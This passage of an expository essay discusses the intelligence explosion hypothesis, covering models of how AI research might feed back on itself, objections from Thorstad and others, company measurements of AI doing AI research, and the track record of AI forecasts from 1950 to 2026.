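| Length of the tenth doubling | 27 days | 7.5 years |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient | 3.8 years | 33 years |

In the left-hand column, the model reaches infinity after four years, so in reality something it leaves out would have to end the acceleration. In the right-hand column, progress never stops but keeps slowing.

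Both numbers can change. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people still do the last tenth at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, and *m* falls toward 1 as research nears that limit. *d* rises when a technology nears a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that software already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help much more with some kinds of research than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that fade when the easier work runs out.

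Above the threshold, progress would speed up even without growth in the number of human researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Below it, AI can still improve quickly as long as companies keep buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore lists self-improvement as only one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing systems, finding a new approach, and having large numbers of AI systems work together. The report conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold every year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

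### Forecasts of the interval

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If the probability rises linearly between those points, it passes 50% after about 24 years. This fits Chalmers's "within decades" but would hardly count as an explosion.

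Grace and colleagues also asked about the feedback argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years as a result. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave dramatically faster technological progress a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers are compatible because HLMI only has to be feasible, and it could be years before such machines do most research.

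The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has a much shorter interval, with superintelligence arriving within a year of fully automated coding. Automated coding is much easier to achieve than HLMI, so the interval from HLMI would be even shorter. The scenario is not the group's median forecast.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI systems first help programmers, then handle parts of a project, and finally do research on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but those at universities were more skeptical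 of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That share probably overstates concern in the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and personal contacts. Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion expected companies to use systems that can do AI research only internally. If they do, outsiders may not know that the interval has begun until it is well under way.

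Professional forecasters were more doubtful around the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which the median probability that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that they would then improve fast enough, and for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

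Thorstad points out how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of an explosion therefore assume *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this starts with a very low probability and so needs very strong evidence. Fast growth in the past isn't enough, because it often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 fitted world population with a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026.

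Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

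The growth model already includes this effect, and the chip example shows that it needn't prevent acceleration. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more research than the one before, so *d* was about 1.14. If the chips had designed their own successors, and doubling the transistors had doubled the rate of research, each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the previous one. But people did most of the designing, and nobody has shown that research ability rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

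Thorstad denies that it does. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvement in results. This is a more serious problem for the explosion than ideas getting harder to find would be alone, because it means that *m* could be far below 2. However, how fast progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. A program's chess rating may rise by the same number of points each time its computing power doubles, which looks slow. But if every additional point on some scale of AI ability made research 20% more productive, a steady rise in points would make research grow exponentially. The actual percentage has to be measured.

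Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest component allows, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. Chalmers had allowed for such limits by requiring the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and expect growth to level off into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity. They add that nobody knows where it would level off. It could be just above human ability or far beyond it, and we can't tell which from Thorstad's examples from other fields.

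His criticism of Chalmers's evidence is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, but who designed a computer when most people would have designed nothing important. This is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing's achievement also depended on his talent for design, and many people more intelligent than him could not have done the same. The example therefore gives little reason to expect proportionate gains after dozens of generations of machines.

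### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, have tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from public data. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has four steps, restated here in terms of *m* and *d*:

1. The efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Keeping up a steady pace thus took twice the effort for each doubling of efficiency, so *d* is about 2.
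2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
3. For *m* to reach 2 as well, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research done. Each point then has to add about 15%, continuously compounded.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point.

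Since 9% is less than 15%, the feedback is below the threshold. On these figures *m* is about 1.5, and if companies stopped adding chips and staff, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict this, because feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress, though it can't keep speeding it up by itself.

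The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean about 4% a point. But they also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which the fourfold gain would exceed.

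The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them write in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Training computation may be a bottleneck. Some new algorithms help much only in very large training runs, so automated researchers might discover excellent methods that nobody has enough chips to use. But researchers may have found this kind of algorithm only because their companies kept building larger systems and had little reason to look for methods that work on a fixed number of chips.

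Another is that AI may improve mainly at work whose results a computer can check, such as making training software faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to these "narrow" abilities is more likely in the near term than one that also covers the abilities most jobs require. AI research could then speed up dramatically while HLMI remained some way off. This is Chalmers's point about programming ability, and it means a limited intelligence explosion could start before machines match human minds in general.

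### Measurements of AI doing AI research

In September 2026, 22 researchers argued that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their paper, which has the same title. Much of the evidence consists of measurements that AI companies have made of their own work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about one set of them, explains that Anthropic's figures made "recursive self-improvement" a popular phrase on social media. These are the main results from the two companies, including some that Cunningham and colleagues cite:

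| What the company measured | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | from under 5% in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision | from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| How often Claude makes a better research decision than a human researcher | from 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
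| Share of research computing used by AI for internal coding | a hundredfold increase in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Length of research tasks that AI completes routinely | days of a staff member's time, as of September 2026 | OpenAI |

The share of code is the least informative of these figures, because programming is only part of research and a long program can contain few ideas. The 26% is more relevant, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, there would be only a modest speed-up of about 35%. The speed-up grows quickly only as the share left to people becomes small, and would reach tenfold if Claude did 90% of the work instantly.

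OpenAI's claim about tasks that take days also needs qualification, because in October its agents still failed most research tasks that take four to eight hours. They may regularly complete longer tasks, but they probably fail most of the ones they attempt.

METR has run a more independent test, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models the contest's record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The contest fits this comparison, since its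 participants had taken most of the easy gains before the agents started.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors focus mainly on what would happen if AI could do all of this research. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Because developers can copy AI systems, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to the paper's figures, as reported by 董 in the Chinese press account *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, studies of three areas of AI research found that when research effort doubles, efficiency eventually doubles between 1.2 and 1.9 times. In the growth model, this puts *d* between about 1.4 and 1.8. If AI does all the research and *m* is 2, progress accelerates for every value of *d* in that range. The paper estimates that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about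 five weeks.

This is consistent with the finding that feedback is still too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues ask about a time when people still do much of the research, and they assume lower returns. With the paper's returns, their threshold of 15% a point would fall to between 8% and 13%, so the fourfold gain would exceed it only near the top of the range.

The projection also assumes that the same returns would hold with millions of automated researchers, which no historical data cover. A million researchers can't run a million large experiments on the chips that a few thousand people share today. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account, the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능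 폭발, 인류 위협*, a Korean account, adds that the paper's authors think AI could do most of the work in months-long research projects within two years. Clark went further in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

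## How past predictions have turned out

Nobody can check Clark's forecast before the end of 2028. But people have been predicting when machines will reach human level since 1950, and most of the early dates have passed.

### Six early dates

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | In five minutes of questioning, a computer will fool an average person 30% of the time | about 2000 |
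| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "within a generation" |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Machines will match human intelligence | 2010 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Machines will exceed human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |

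Every predicted date except Vinge's has passed without the predicted machine appearing. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has four years left. Turing's standard was by far the easiest to meet, and language models have since met it, more than twenty years late.

Writers often treat Simon's sentence as a prediction for 1985, and the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it under that year. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, dates it to 1960, so it was due in 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that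 machines do better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon was describing which jobs people would keep once machines could technically do all of them, so his prediction was close to HLMI without the condition on cost.

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central estimate moved 15 years later. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. This guess was conditional on someone building such a machine within the next hundred years, which he thought likely. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In 1965 he said only that his prediction was more likely than not to come true, so the fact that it didn't doesn't refute him.

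Minsky may never have made the most famous of these predictions. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot that could explore the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy, who said that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. The 1967 sentence in the table is certainly Minsky's, and it was also optimistic.

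The failure of Moravec's predicted date is more informative because the hardware did become available. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers performed more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times his later estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make them think, as one would expect from Hanson's objection about software.

These quotations exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply specialist rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders.

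In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists (63 by AI Impacts' count) working in or near AI, and their answers were more cautious than the famous predictions. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median wait at 50 years, the third longest in the eleven surveys it compares, so early researchers as a group were no more optimistic than later ones. Still, nearly six in ten were too optimistic, since the dates they chose had passed by 2022. Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some of them may have picked 50 only because 20 seemed too soon.

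### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 dated predictions. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the forecaster thought there was a 50% chance, or the median answer if a prediction summarized several experts. If a forecaster had dated only superintelligence, or only AI below human level, he used that date unchanged.

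Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39%). The two distributions looked almost identical, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing they could detect. Theory gave them reason to expect this, because experts develop good judgment on repeated tasks with prompt feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get no feedback.

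The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data contained no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and its label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could make it only because the data were public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

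| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ considerably, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers favour dates 10 to 25 years away most strongly, and they chose their field partly because they thought it would succeed.

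Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look like the whole set of predictions, and inferred that recent predictions probably share the faults of the failed ones. AI Impacts rejects this inference because only short predictions have had time to fail, so the failed ones should have shorter waits on average. Suppose that in 1990 a third of forecasters predict a wait of 10 years, a third 20 and a third 30. By 2012 the predictions for 2000 and 2010 have failed, while those for 2020 are still open. The failed predictions average 15 years and the whole set averages 20. If the two groups instead look alike, later forecasters must have been choosing shorter waits than earlier ones did.

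After removing duplicates and doubtful entries, AI Impacts had 65 predictions, which it describes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The predicted wait for machines to match human minds hardly depended on when people made the prediction (the correlation was 0.13). The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, whose waits were all shorter than the later median of about 30 years.

If forecasts always put AI the same number of years away, it could mean that forecasters ignored the evidence and kept choosing a comfortably distant date, but it could also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already, and learns nothing that changes that estimate, will always give a median forecast of 20 years away.

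There is little evidence for another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If it were true, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation between age and predicted wait of −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier found that only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

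There is better evidence that public predictions lean early because of who makes them. People who volunteered a date gave one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that optimists' tendency to become experts could move median dates about two decades earlier still. However, the median date in its corrected collection of predictions was 2037, which looked optimistic in 2015 and is now in the same decade as the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-centric models.

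### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters have given themselves more to be scored on. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

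| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
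| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Their largest error was on Cybench, where some forecasters wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error arose because the survey started from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. Even threefold growth from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

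The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts were slightly less accurate, measured by squared error, than answering 50% to every question.

On similar questions, members of the LEAP panel expected much slower progress than occurred. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most members expected. Epoch AI confirms that the score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports a score of 94% for September 2026, close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts,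 superforecasters and the public. He says the best system reached 53% a year before that date. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Mathematics produced the largest miss. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI were elated when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium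 Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to check the proof. If it holds, AI solved the problem 21 months after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

Independent referees have tested AI on easier research problems. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems known to have solutions of 12 pages or less, and had 30 experts grade the anonymous answers. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model it runs on, solved seven by itself.

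Researchers did better on some practical milestones. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey for AI Impacts, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. RE-Bench includes a similar fine-tuning task, and the best AI result on the benchmark has passed the human experts' baseline, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. At least the fine-tuning milestone therefore looks likely to be met on time.

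### The pace of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* gives many numbers for specific dates, and its authors have graded them by *pace of progress*. A pace of 65% means that a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% after more data came in. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

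The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

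The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on the method they used. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The prediction about time horizons, an important one, also had two possible grades. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

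By November, AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a stage the scenario reaches five months later. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. But the 1.7 figure rests on METR's rough estimate, so it is less certain than a benchmark score.

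### Company leaders

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, is harsher. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The incorrect ones included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to establish a success rate.

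The two verdicts differ partly because the website counts a late success as a failure. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that this would happen within three to six months. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code in May 2026, so the prediction came roughly true, many months late, at one company unusually keen to use AI. It was much further off as a claim about everyone's code.

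Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, a higher share than Anthropic itself reported for May. Amodei said the same month that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Given how often OpenAI's agents still failed at long research tasks in October, even the later end of that range, January 2027, looks optimistic unless Anthropic's systems are far better.

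### Too soon in one case, too late in the other

For decades, forecasters predicted human-level machines too early, and recently they have predicted benchmark results too late. Part of this contrast arises because we can't yet check every forecast. Human-level machine intelligence has not arrived, so the only forecasts of it we can show to be wrong are those that were too early. Someone who said in 1972 that it would take 200 years may have been badly wrong, but nobody can show that yet. Benchmark forecasts come due every year, and they can turn out too early or too late.

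A benchmark is also a narrower target than HLMI. It consists of chosen tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train their models for it. HLMI also covers work that nobody has thought to test. Simon and his colleagues confused the two kinds of target. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period on the researchers' faith that a program that played great chess would reach "the core of human intellectual behavior". In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after that prediction, but it could do nothing except play chess.

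A forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's next test score and overestimate its practical effects. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. This was more than the 4% most panelists had expected, but small compared with the progress in mathematics, and he sees no large effect yet on employment or GDP. Revenue is the strongest evidence against this pattern, because customers have paid for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

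Forecasters in the 1960s also had no measured trend to extend, whereas those in 2025 had two, a slow one from before 2024 and a faster one since. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals. Its score rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and 40%, and four more doublings take it past 90%. The first doubling adds two percentage points and the fifth adds 15, so anyone who extends the early gains in a straight line will forecast scores that are far too low.

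### Short-range success and the long-range date

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, and those with later dates did slightly better. Good one-year forecasts in this survey are therefore not evidence for an early date. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI. When Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that it was several decades away, mainly because he thought benchmarks were a poor guide to how far AI still had to go. If both men expected the same FrontierMath score, that result would give no reason to prefer either date.

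Comparing the surveys gives more support to early dates. The AI Digest respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while most LEAP panelists' forecasts were far too low. But people who follow AI news closely enough to answer such a survey for fun would probably know more about benchmarks even if they are wrong about HLMI.

Individual records are also mixed. Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters, but she also made the 2052 forecast, and her forecast for 2026 time horizons soon looked too low. A wrong estimate of the rate of progress also causes larger errors in more distant dates, as Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If a forecaster thinks an ability doubles every six months when it doubles every four, the predicted date is two months late for the next doubling, which hardly anyone would notice, but two and a half years late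 for the fifteenth.

Questions on which the camps disagree would be a better test. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Someone who expects HLMI in the 2050s should give a far lower probability, so one view will look noticeably worse by the end of 2027. AI revenue and the share of real work that AI does can show which view is more accurate sooner, but less clearly.

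A forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions may still be poor at other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal the best people on standard questions about events. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such programs about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, they did significantly worse. Human forecasters may not share this weakness. But the survey dates for HLMI answer a conditional question, and almost none of the successful forecasts of 2025 and 2026 did.

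## The assumption that no catastrophe intervenes

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, while other forecasters have excluded only a global catastrophe, only human extinction, or only a deliberate decision to slow down. Forecasters must account for any disruption they don't exclude, so two people who agree about how hard AI is and how likely a war is can publish different dates. Chalmers's qualifier, "absent defeaters", is the broadest of these conditions, and critics have attacked it directly.

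### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers starts from the principle that someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favorable circumstances will do it. If intelligent systems can create more intelligent ones but don't, the reason must be either motivation or circumstances. He calls disasters and resource shortages *situational* defeaters. The *motivational* defeaters are disinclination, when people don't want to build the machines, and active prevention, when somebody stops those who do.

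He gives reasons for thinking each kind possible, but no probabilities. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously. He can't rule out that a global war, or an accident with self-replicating nanomachines, would end technological progress before human-level AI arrives. Shortages worry him less. Although most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need, he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines, which would probably find further sources themselves. As for motives, most people may turn against the project as it gets closer to success, and governments could use laws, money or armies to prevent it, but he doubts they could do so indefinitely.

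A defeater can also come after human-level AI. Machines more intelligent than people might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that successors would not be in their interest. They might also be able to stop anyone else from building them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building such a machine on purpose and called it an "AI Nanny". *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal issue on Chalmers's paper, describes it as a mildly superhuman machine with powers of surveillance that would put off an intelligence explosion forever, or until people understood how to bring one about safely. An AI Nanny could block superintelligence, but it could hardly delay human-level AI, because nobody could build it until machines had reached roughly that level. Anyone who forecasts dates for both human-level AI and superintelligence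 therefore needs to say which date assumes that no defeater intervenes.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. Muehlhauser, who restated the argument more precisely, was more doubtful about disinclination. He thought a lasting lack of interest was unlikely because people are very curious and human-level AI could bring its creators power. He found active prevention hard to predict, but the history of nuclear weapons gave him little encouragement, because states kept making them more powerful after seeing what the first ones did. The disasters he listed included asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, and nuclear and biological war.

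Muehlhauser mainly changed the time scale. Chalmers had written of centuries and decades, while Muehlhauser allowed 150 years for human-level AI and two decades for each later step, so that superintelligence would arrive within about two centuries. The tighter limit makes the no-catastrophe condition matter more. A collapse that stopped research for a hundred years might not falsify a claim about "centuries", but it would use up two thirds of the 150 years.

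### How much each condition excludes

The table compares how the conditions treat three events: a war that stops the production of advanced chips for several years, a worldwide ten-year moratorium on AI development, and human extinction. "Excluded" means the forecaster ignores the event, and "counted" means the forecaster must allow for it by lowering the probability or moving the date.

Some forecasts are unconditional. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. If a nuclear war had ended research in 1975, that would have counted against his forecast. Good did add a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but it applies only to his claim that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

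Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, a short essay on superhuman machines, makes an open-ended prediction, in contrast to Good's near date. It argues that people need only keep producing better computers, and that they will do so "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

| Condition | War that stops chip production | Ten-year moratorium | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
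| None (Good in 1965; the AI Impacts question on full automation of labor) | counted | counted | counted |
| Humanity does not come to an end (Edge) | counted | counted | excluded |
| No global catastrophe halts progress (Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll) | excluded if the war is a global catastrophe | counted | excluded |
| Science continues without major negative disruption (the AI Impacts question on HLMI) | probably excluded | unclear | excluded |
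| Nobody deliberately slows the work (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | not addressed | excluded | not addressed |
| Absent defeaters (Chalmers) | excluded | excluded | excluded |

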